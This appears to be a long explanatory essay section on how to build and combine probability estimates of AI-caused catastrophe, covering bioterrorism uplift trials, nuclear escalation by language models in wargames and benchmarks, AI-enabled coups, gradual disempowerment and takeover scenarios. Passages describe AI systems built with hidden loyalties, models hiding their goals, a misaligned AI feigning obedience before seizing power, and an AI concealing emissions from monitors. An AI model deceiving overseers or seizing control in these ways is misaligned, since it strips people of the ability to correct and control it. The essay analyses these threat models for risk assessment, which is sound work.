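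The remaining 0.1 percentage points may understate AI's share of the risk in a world with safeguards. Checks on DNA orders would also stop some people who never used AI, so the risk without AI might fall below 0.3%. A fair comparison needs two forecasts that assume the checks are in place, one with AI and one without.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies the same method to a smaller set of attackers, estimating the annual probability that a terrorist acting alone causes an epidemic. That probability might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and a study of how attackers operate also found a significant effect. The estimate draws on historical cases and expert judgment. The reviewers' own forecasts were in a similar range but very uncertain.

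### A test in the laboratory

These forecasts depend on whether AI can enable a beginner to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

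The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with nobody to teach them. The main test required them to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if language models had doubled the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

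The models helped most with cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with them and 55.3% without. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments to use. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Before the results came out, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected AI to help far more than it did. Their median predictions were 12% success without language models and 27% with them. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

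They also considered a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median forecast in that case was 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in skill would only about double the risk. One likely reason is that an attacker also needs materials, a plan and the will to kill. The question also covered accidental laboratory leaks, most of which don't involve beginners.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against relying on the difficulty of laboratory work for protection. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The trial partly supports their warning, because beginners did much better at cell culture than the researchers had expected, even without AI, although very few completed the whole sequence.

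The trial measured how much AI helped an average volunteer, but most of the danger may come from a few unusually able and determined people. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and may benefit more from its good advice. In one respect the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants were given a laboratory and materials and never had to carry out the whole process. The models date from the summer of 2025, so the result is a poor guide to newer models' abilities.

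### From an epidemic to extinction

Covid-19 killed many times more people than an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would, and nobody counts it as an existential catastrophe. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates its higher risk with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic. To use any of these forecasts in a doom figure, someone has to estimate how many such epidemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse.

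That estimate matters more than anything the trial could measure. Suppose AI adds 1.2 percentage points a year to the risk of an epidemic. If one such epidemic in 10,000 would end humanity, AI adds about a 1 in 800,000 risk of extinction a year. If one in 100 would, AI adds about a 1 in 8,000 risk. (Both fractions are invented.) AI could also raise the fraction by helping to design a deadlier pathogen, or lower it by speeding up the search for a vaccine.

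A 2025 RAND Corporation report examined this last step. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They did not consider whether an AI would try to do so.

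They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, and might rebuild. Pathogens were a plausible threat, but a single one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. An AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by having factories produce vast amounts of gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, if it could hide this from international monitors.

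The team thinks none of this could happen by accident. The AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep working after society had collapsed. The report gives no probability for any of these conditions.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had taken control would have no reason to hurry, because it would have billions of years to kill everyone. It could order some people to kill others, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. This is a strong objection to using the RAND report as evidence against extinction after a takeover. It is much weaker for AI misuse or AI-fuelled war, because a terrorist or a government at war doesn't control the survivors.

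The RAND report is therefore a reason to keep the contribution of misuse and war small in a figure that counts only extinction, but it is a weaker reason if a collapse with survivors also counts. The claim about nuclear winter is also open to dispute, since Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord for the possibility that a nuclear winter could cause a famine severe enough to end humanity.

### How AI could make war more likely

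Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still affect those decisions.

If AI lets one side plan and carry out an attack in minutes, the other side has to be ready to respond just as fast. Leaders then have less time to check a report, consult an ally or call the rival government. They may also not understand why a system recommends what it does, and so not know whether to trust it.

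**False warnings.** A system that watches for missile attacks can mistake something harmless for one, because there are almost no real examples to train it on. A human officer may catch the error, but may also stop checking after seeing the system get thousands of routine cases right.

AI that could find hidden submarines or missiles would undermine deterrence by threatening a state's ability to retaliate. Fear of such AI could have the same effect, because a government that wrongly believes its submarines are exposed has the same reason to fire first as one whose submarines really are. AI-assisted hacking could add to this fear by giving one state access to another's secrets.

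A state may attack a rival to stop it from building AI that would give the rival a decisive military advantage, even if no one ever builds such AI.

Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggests that a nuclear threat may also be more credible when an automated system would carry it out, because the government has less power to back down. This could deter an attack, but if one came anyway, or if the system falsely detected one, leaders would have fewer chances to stop the war.

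### Language models in simulated crises

Payne had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side could see the other's choice in advance. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident or an officer acting without orders.

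Every game included nuclear threats or alerts. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, or went further in 86% of its games. Gemini did so in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. The models sometimes became less aggressive, but none made a concession, however badly it was losing.

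GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In real crises, governments may set deadlines and believe they are about to lose something vital, so a model that seems cautious in an ordinary test may not stay cautious. But Payne used different stories for the games with and without deadlines, so something else in the stories may explain part of the difference.

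Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested more models with much shorter problems. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models had to recommend one option from a fixed list. The researchers repeated every question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in military doctrine, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

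When the same model was asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% some answers chose a nuclear option while others did not. A government that asked once could therefore receive a recommendation that the model would not give if asked again. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

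Nuclear use was common in Payne's games and very rare in the benchmark. Payne's models played many turns against an opponent and could win or lose, while those in the benchmark answered a single question. The two experiments also used different models, apart from GPT-5.2. Since the rate depends so much on the set-up, neither experiment can show how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

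Even a reliable rate would not give AI's share of the risk of war, because human advisers sometimes recommend force too. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios, but they cite an earlier wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That comparison puts AI in the experts' place, so it doesn't show what AI advice adds. To find out, researchers would have to give AI advice to one group of experts and withhold it from another.

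A forecaster would still have to estimate how often severe crises occur, how often AI changes the advice leaders receive, how often leaders follow that advice, and how often this leads to a war they would otherwise have avoided. The experiments help with only some of these estimates. Neither gives a probability of war with or without AI, nor do RAND or Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. Someone who includes AI-fuelled war in a doom figure on this evidence has to use their own judgment to choose the number.

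### Counting the same risk twice

An ordinary forecast of nuclear war probably already includes AI's share of the risk, so adding a separate estimate of that share risks counting it twice. An expert who estimates the risk of nuclear war this century will have thought about what armed forces might do with AI, even if the question didn't mention it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of an existential nuclear war is 0.6% if armed forces keep AI out of their command systems and 1.4% if they adopt it, and that there is a 50% chance they adopt it. The overall forecast is the average of the two risks, 1%. If they were certain not to adopt it, the forecast would be 0.6%, so AI already accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the 1%.

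| How the risks are listed | Nuclear war | AI-fuelled nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part listed separately | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1% |
| AI's part left under nuclear war | 1% | Not listed | 1% |
| AI's part counted twice | 1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| AI's part counted twice, with adoption treated as certain | 1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

An AI doom figure can correctly include the 0.4 points, but adding them to the full 1% for nuclear war counts them twice. The error is easy to miss in this example because the inflated total of 1.4% is also the correct risk if adoption is certain.

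The 0.8 points in the last row measure how much higher the risk of nuclear war would be if armed forces adopted AI than if they didn't. The 0.4 points also account for the chance that they won't. If every nuclear power announced tomorrow that it was adopting AI, AI's contribution would double to 0.8 points and the forecast of nuclear war would rise to 1.4%, even with no change in how dangerous people think the technology is.

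Pandemic risk can also be counted twice, for example if someone adds a figure for plagues designed with AI to Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. To avoid this, a forecaster needs an estimate of the risk without AI, and few have been published.

### Harm and prevention

AI may also prevent pandemics and wars. It could detect an outbreak early, speed up vaccine development, or show a government that a missile warning is false. AI's gross contribution is the risk of the catastrophes it causes, and its net contribution is that risk minus the risk of the catastrophes it prevents.

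Comparing a forecast with AI to a forecast without it gives only AI's net contribution. In the invented example, the risk is 0.6% without AI and 1.4% with it, so the net contribution is 0.8 percentage points. If AI in command systems prevented a third of the wars that would otherwise have happened, the 0.6% would fall to 0.4%, and AI would have to add 1 point of new risk, its gross contribution, to bring the total to 1.4%.

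The net contribution also depends on which dangers are included. The 2025 epidemic forecasts covered only epidemics that humans cause. If AI helped scientists make vaccines faster, it would save people from natural epidemics too, but that benefit would not appear in the forecasts. AI could therefore raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic while lowering the overall risk from epidemics. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could do much to reduce existential risk, but they chose not to work out the net effect.

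Most doom figures, at least as people word them, are gross rather than net, because they don't subtract the risk that AI removes by preventing other catastrophes. Someone could think that AI has a 3% chance of ending humanity but would also reduce the risk from other sources by 4 percentage points. That person's P(doom) is 3%, even though they expect AI to lower the total risk by 1 percentage point.

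Net figures are useful for choosing between a world with AI and a world without it, but they can mislead someone deciding how to regulate AI. A net contribution of zero could mean that AI has no effect on the risk, or that it causes a great deal of harm and prevents an equal amount. In the second case, a government might prevent much of the harm and keep the benefits. For example, an AI system that monitors hospital records for signs of a new disease doesn't need to be able to teach beginners how to make one.

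## Should power concentration and gradual disempowerment count?

Power concentration and gradual disempowerment fit less easily into a doom figure than a plague or a nuclear war, because people may survive them and the AI may be doing exactly what its owners want. Gradual disempowerment may also happen without any one event that could be called the catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument excludes both routes when the AI is obedient, but the forum writer who put AI takeover at about 10% gave roughly 40% to a group of outcomes that includes both.

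### How a small group could seize power

In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The three researchers have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, far beyond the systems of April 2025. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

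Even a dictator depends on soldiers to enforce orders, officials to administer them, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the regime falls. AI could do all of these jobs, and its developers could train it to obey a single person. Soldiers could no longer mutiny if robots had replaced them, and a general strike would do the ruler little harm. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power in a coup.

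Nobody has to plan an AI-enabled coup from the start. In one of the report's scenarios, a government buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers while tensions with a rival are rising. Officials train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody makes clear which comes first, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup. A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

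AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might control military robots. The robots could pass every security test and still turn on the government when the executive ordered it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their true goals until they can act on them. In 2025, however, Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that putting a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult. That could change once AI does the engineering, because fewer people would be there to notice.

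A small group could gain a great advantage by having much better AI than everyone else, even if no army used autonomous robots. Rising costs may leave only a few leading AI projects, or a government may merge them into one. Within each project, executives could demand unrestricted access while denying it to their staff. By 2030, according to the report, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. A group with that workforce could hack the weapons a state already has, or design new ones without human workers who might alert the public. It could also get expert advice on winning elections and finding weaknesses in a constitution. A seizure of power carried out that way might look like the familiar erosion of a democracy.

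These advantages reinforce each other. A head of state with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser could ask it how to persuade the army to accept loyal robots, and whether the robots were loyal enough for a coup. To prevent such coups, Forethought recommends rules that forbid AI to help with them, audits for hidden loyalties, and several independent suppliers of military AI. Making AI reliably obey its owner would not protect against this kind of coup, because the plotters want an obedient AI.

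The report makes a good case that AI could remove obstacles that have stopped many would-be dictators. But governments and companies may not allow this, because armies have good reason to fear robots that obey the wrong person, and politicians have reason to fear each other.

### When is a dictatorship an existential catastrophe?

A successful AI-enabled coup is an existential catastrophe only if the resulting loss is permanent, affects humanity as a whole, and ruins most of what humanity could have achieved. Countries have recovered from many coups, so a coup's success does not guarantee that the loss is permanent.

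Past dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides, the population revolted or a foreign power won a war. AI could make each of these less likely. Forethought argues that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. The regime might then survive even the ruler's death. But a forecaster can't observe that a regime is permanent and has to judge whether anything could still overthrow it, which rulers themselves have often misjudged.

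If the dictatorship covers only one country, people elsewhere can still build a good future, and they may one day help its subjects. According to the report, a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could lead to control of the whole world, because fast progress might make that country far more powerful than any other. The report names the United States as the leader at the time and China as a possible future one. A coup in a country far behind in AI would be a national disaster but would hardly threaten humanity's future.

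The hardest part to judge is how bad the dictatorship would be. A ruler whom nobody can restrain might commit atrocities, or might keep everyone healthy and rich and forbid only opposition. Whether humanity has lost most of its potential in the second case depends on how much someone values self-government. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a commentary on Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories*, would also count a future in which people's average wellbeing is unacceptably low. For her, misery on a large enough scale can be as bad as extinction, even if people keep their autonomy.

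These conditions can make a large difference to a doom figure. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in a leading country, a 30% chance that the plotters then gain control of the world, a 50% chance that their rule is then permanent, and a 70% chance that permanent rule ruins humanity's prospects. Multiplying these gives about 1%, so a forecaster who added the full 10% to a doom figure would overstate this route about tenfold. A forecaster who counted any permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe would leave out the 70% and add 1.5%.

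### How institutions could stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, that people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. Governments serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies do so partly because they need staff and customers. People can withhold these things, which gives them some influence even where they have no vote. If AI does the work instead, governments and companies lose one of their main reasons to look after people.

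In the economy, people would first lose their jobs and then their role in deciding what to invest in and produce. AI-generated content would come to dominate culture, and some of it would succeed by exploiting people's weaknesses. The state could collect its revenue from AI companies and use AI to run its offices and police its streets. The state might become very efficient while ordinary people had less and less say in what it did.

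Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. People who have lost their economic power could turn to politics, but companies that profit from AI can spend their wealth on lobbying. The government could regulate those companies, but it would depend on them for revenue. Citizens could organise against both, but they would have to do it through media full of AI-generated persuasion while AI-assisted police watched them.

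Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of power would be global and permanent. It could even end in extinction, because an economy run by AI might have other uses for the land, energy and other resources people need. They argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. If a company or ministry serves people only because it needs them, an AI that faithfully serves the institution would remove its reason to serve people.

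*Gradual Disempowerment* includes rentier states in its evidence. The governments of these countries live off oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their citizens' work, and many give their citizens little say. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A commenter on the paper wanted more evidence of this kind and more concrete scenarios. A profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, says the process could be an existential catastrophe but notes disagreement over how serious the problem is.

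### Advice, ownership and the meaning of "aligned"

Critics doubt that people with capable and honest AI advisers would let gradual disempowerment happen. Anyone could ask an AI whether society was heading that way and what to do about it. For the process to continue, people would have to fail to ask, ignore the answers, or have no AI willing to give good ones.

Defenders of the argument respond that it matters who asks the AI for help, since governments and companies will probably control the most capable systems. An AI that obeys the law might tell a citizen that the country needs radical reform but decline to help, because the necessary steps would undermine the government.

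Advice can also shift power by itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers affect how fast this happens. A company might check before release that no single answer could do much harm, but an answer can do more harm as the user trusts the system more. Limiting a system to advice is therefore a less reliable safeguard, but this doesn't show that the advice would be bad. A good adviser could gain the same influence and use it to persuade people to keep some decisions for themselves.

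Another objection is that people would keep their legal power. If everyone owned shares in an index fund, they would receive some of the profits from AI without working, and voters could tax the rest. But during an economic upheaval, much of the new wealth might go to new companies the funds did not yet own. Shares and votes also have value only while the state protects them. A government that no longer needed its citizens might keep protecting their rights out of principle or habit, but it would have less to lose if it stopped.

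How likely someone finds gradual disempowerment therefore depends on why they think institutions serve people today. If institutions do so mainly because they need people's work, AI threatens the whole arrangement, but if they do so mainly because of laws, customs and shared convictions, the arrangement could last long after most people have stopped earning a living.

Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would solve this kind of problem, at least in one sense of the word. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument usually mean something weaker by "aligned", which is that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of. Such an AI can still help an institution that has stopped serving people. If "aligned" instead means that AI acts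 on the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, people could lose their influence against their will only if alignment had failed. That outcome would then count as misaligned takeover, and someone with a narrow count might already have included it.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Many people imagine an existential catastrophe as a sudden event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the risk of such an event decisive, and quotes Ord, who understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in sum. She calls a risk accumulative if smaller harms weaken society over a long time, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

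For example, AI-generated lies could make people distrust their health officials, automation could put many people out of work, and hackers with AI tools could repeatedly damage hospitals and banks. None of this would end civilisation, but a society in that condition might collapse if a severe pandemic then arrived. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

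The collapse she describes differs from gradual disempowerment, in which institutions may keep running smoothly without people. The collapse also has several causes, so whether AI counts as one depends on the rule used. Under a proximate-cause rule, only the pandemic would count. Under the but-for test, AI would also count if a healthier society would have survived the same pandemic.

Vredenburgh uses the 2008 financial crisis to explain why people may not notice an accumulative risk in time. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not prompt stricter rules. The system looked sound until reserves had fallen so low that a shock could bring it down. This partly answers *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which asks whether people could respond to the problems as they emerge. They could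 respond to mass unemployment, which everyone would notice, but a slow loss of resilience might give no warning until it was too late.

She also points out that accumulative risk does not depend on extremely powerful AI. Even if technical progress stopped tomorrow, companies and governments could still build fragile systems with the AI they already have. A figure that assumes AGI, such as Beckstead's, leaves out a collapse caused by weaker AI.

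Decisive and accumulative risks can overlap. According to Ord, the decisive moment is the point at which humanity fails. A slow process can have such a point even if nobody recognises it until decades later, and Ord listed a slow slide into a future run by AI among the threats. A long decline can also end suddenly in a coup. Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to exclude a catastrophe from a doom figure.

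### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat people as onlookers. The feedback loops in their scenarios only make matters worse, and he thinks they neglect the ones that could slow or reverse a trend, such as strikes, protests and political movements.

Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects different countries to take different paths. The European Union, which has strong worker protections, might cope better than the United States, and China's government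 tightly controls how companies deploy AI. He therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose their power in the same way.

These are good reasons to give less probability to a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness, but weaker reasons to lower the whole doom figure. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The mill owners of 1812 also still needed workers, which gave workers the kind of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Differences between countries would offer less protection if the countries that kept people in charge fell behind economically and militarily.

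Resistance could also create other dangers. Jedlička can imagine a conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has pushed aside. If a government used AI to crush the revolt and then kept its emergency powers forever, that would be power concentration. The forecaster would have to move some probability to that route from another, and the total might barely change.

He thinks the worst disruption could come before the technology does. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect extremely powerful AI to arrive soon. If the upheaval destroyed civilisation, beliefs about AI would be the cause, as they would be if two states fought over an AI that neither ever built. Someone who includes that war in a doom figure should include the upheaval too.

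### Arguments for and against counting them

Someone who counts misaligned takeover without extinction can't consistently exclude power concentration and gradual disempowerment on the grounds that people survive them. Carlsmith's last two premises concern people who have permanently lost their power but may still be alive. If permanently losing power to machines with the wrong goals is an existential catastrophe, losing it to a dictator or to institutions that no longer respond to anyone could equally be one, because the victims' prospects could be just as poor.

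There is also a strong case that AI would be a cause of both power concentration and gradual disempowerment. Without AI, a dictator would need people to carry out orders, and an economy would need people to work. That dependence protects people, so AI is as clearly a but-for cause here as it is in most cases of misuse or war.

The main argument against counting them is that the doom figure would then measure political judgement as much as expectations about AI. Two people may expect the same technology and still give very different figures because one trusts courts and elections more than the other. Even if they agree on everything that will happen, they may disagree about whether a future of universal surveillance and comfort is a tyranny or a success. A reader who sees only their two percentages can't tell whether they disagree about facts or about values.

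As with pandemics and wars, the figure should include only the part of the risk of permanent tyranny that AI adds. People feared such tyranny before AI. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, published in 1949, describes a regime that relies on human police and intends to rule forever. Someone who has long feared such a regime could mistakenly attribute the whole danger to AI.

Takeover figures also depend on political judgement, since a forecaster has to guess whether governments will ban dangerous research or insist on safety tests, so the need for such judgement is not by itself a reason to leave a route out. Disagreement over values is a more serious difficulty, and it is worse for gradual disempowerment than for power concentration, because many people might welcome a future in which AI runs everything well, while few would want a permanent world dictator.

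Both routes therefore belong in a broad count if AI is necessary for the loss and the loss is permanent, worldwide and drastic. A forecaster who includes them should also say whether losing power but living comfortably counts as a drastic loss, because the answer may change the figure a lot.

### What the published estimates cover

Few published estimates isolate either power concentration or gradual disempowerment. Forethought describes the risk of extreme harm from AI-enabled coups as significant if nobody intervenes, but thinks countermeasures could make it very low. The forum writer's 40% combines the two routes and also covers loss of democracy. Christiano's 15% for other irreversible failures covers both permanent dystopia and quite different mistakes. Critch's 50% for industrial dehumanization counts only futures in which everyone is dead by 2050.

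*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that the gradual scenarios it discusses are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Because this is a ratio, turning it into a probability requires an estimate for the other dangers. Someone who put those at 20% would put the gradual scenarios at 2%. The forum writer's 40% is far from this guess, but the two are hard to compare because the 40% includes power concentration, which the guess treats as a separate and more likely danger.

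The 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett comes closest to a group estimate. It includes a scenario in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals while people lose some of their influence. But the survey gives that scenario's share of existential catastrophes due to AI, not how likely the scenario is. The scenario also covers only systems with the wrong goals, so a future in which obedient AI makes people irrelevant would belong under "other".

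A category's name may not show which outcomes it covers. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Its "extinction doctrine" includes gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand control to AI, and futures in which humanity survives under permanent subjugation. Power concentration, in which a small group dominates the world through AI it controls, falls under a separate "dominance doctrine".

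Amadori and colleagues also reproduce a list of doom figures from Wikipedia, which they describe as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. The list gives 50% for Christiano, which is close to the total in his 2023 breakdown but more than twice his figure for takeover. It gives 10–25% for Amodei, with a note that this includes intentional misuse. Neither man was estimating extinction from loss of control alone, so a reader who compared the two numbers on that basis would be misled.

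### A coup whose leaders lose control of their AI

A catastrophe could begin as power concentration and end as misaligned takeover. Suppose a president uses AI-controlled forces to seize power and then dismisses the generals and engineers who understood those forces. Five years later, the AI stops obeying and takes control of the world.

If people attempt a coup with AI that they have unwittingly failed to align, Forethought thinks the coup might succeed for a time before the AI seizes power for itself. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that the attempt would make AI takeover much easier, because the plotters have to trust the AI with the means of seizing power and can't easily use other people to keep it under control.

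A counterpoint in the same discussion is that if an AI took over a country and then handed power to the person who had told it to, that would be some evidence that alignment is working. The evidence would be limited, because a misaligned AI might hand over power and wait for a better opportunity.

The right classification depends on when recovery became impossible. If the president's regime could still have fallen when the AI rebelled, the AI's takeover was the decisive loss, and even a narrow count should include it. If the president had already made a terrible regime permanent, the existential catastrophe happened under human rule, and the AI only replaced the ruler. Critch sorts his mixed cases by a similar rule.

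This rule determines where to list the catastrophe but not what caused it. If the dismissed generals would have noticed the AI's behavior and shut it down, preventing the coup would have prevented the takeover. If the AI would have escaped anyway, the coup made no difference to the outcome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 6% chance of a coup whose leaders would gain permanent control of the world if their AI stayed obedient. In a third of these cases, the AI takes over before the leaders' rule becomes permanent. Then 2 percentage points belong under misaligned takeover and 4 under power concentration, if permanent rule by the leaders would be bad enough to count. Excluding the 2 points from a narrow count because humans started the coup would leave out real takeovers by misaligned AI.

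### A voluntary handover to AI successors

People might also give up power on purpose. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. Carlsmith excludes a future in which humanity knowingly chooses to share power with AI.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished. AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get desirable things, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. A successful handover could avoid the first two and still involve the third. The paper proposes that people could lack direct control over AI and still keep control of the things they care about. On that view, a handover is a catastrophe only if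 people lose control of those things.

Whether handing control to AI counts as doom depends a lot on who decides to do it. If nearly everyone agreed after a long and open debate, and could later change their minds, it would be strange to call the result doom. If one company or government decided for everyone else, the handover would also be an act of power concentration. And if millions of firms and offices each handed over a little because their competitors had, there might never have been a decision about the handover as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues would recognise that as gradual disempowerment, even though somebody had chosen every step.

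Consent can also be hard to judge when AI has influenced the people who give it. Voters who have relied on an AI adviser for every important choice for decades might sincerely agree when it recommends that AI should govern. They might be right, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that the handover was in their interest than agreement from people who still checked the adviser's answers. An irreversible handover would also bind later generations, who never had a vote.

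In the hardest case, people choose to have fewer and fewer children, the last of them die contented, and their AI successors build a flourishing civilisation. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Kasirzadeh defines existential risk by what happens to humanity, so humanity's disappearance would count. She notes that Bostrom's definition instead refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include the successors. By his definition, humans could die out without an existential catastrophe, as long as the successors had the kind of future he considers desirable.

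## Can the figures for separate routes be added, and which total should guide decisions?

Adding the probabilities of separate routes gives the right total only if no two routes overlap. Christiano could add his 22% for takeover to his 9% for mass death because the 9% covered only deaths without a takeover. Critch kept his two figures from overlapping by counting every mixed case under loss of control.

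Many people instead estimate a standalone probability for each danger, such as how likely a coup would be to ruin humanity's future if nothing else ruined it first. Standalone probabilities can overlap, because a takeover may come first in a future where a coup would otherwise have succeeded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned takeover has a standalone probability of 20% over some period, power concentration 10%, and misuse and war together 10%. Suppose also that the three are independent, so that knowing whether one would happen tells a forecaster nothing about the others. Humanity then has an 80% chance of avoiding takeover and a 90% chance of avoiding each of the other two. Its chance of avoiding all three is

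0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648

The total risk is therefore 35.2%, although the three figures add up to 40%. The sum is 4.8 points too high because it counts some futures more than once. In 4.4% of futures, two of the routes would each have been enough for a catastrophe, so the sum counts those futures twice. It counts another 0.2% of futures three times, because all three routes would each have been enough.

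Adding the figures causes little error when the risks are small. If the three figures were 2%, 1% and 1%, the total would be 3.95% instead of 4%. Large risks can add up to an impossible total. The forum post *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* uses 90% for AI, 10% for biological risks and 1% for asteroids, which add up to 101%. These numbers are still consistent, because the events are independent and more than one could occur.

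The same multiplication works for any number of independent threats. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) uses it to estimate the long-term prospects of civilisations. For each threat, it starts by treating every survival rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, so the average chance of survival is one half. Before any further evidence, the chance of surviving *N* threats is therefore (1/2)^*N*, or about 3% for five threats.

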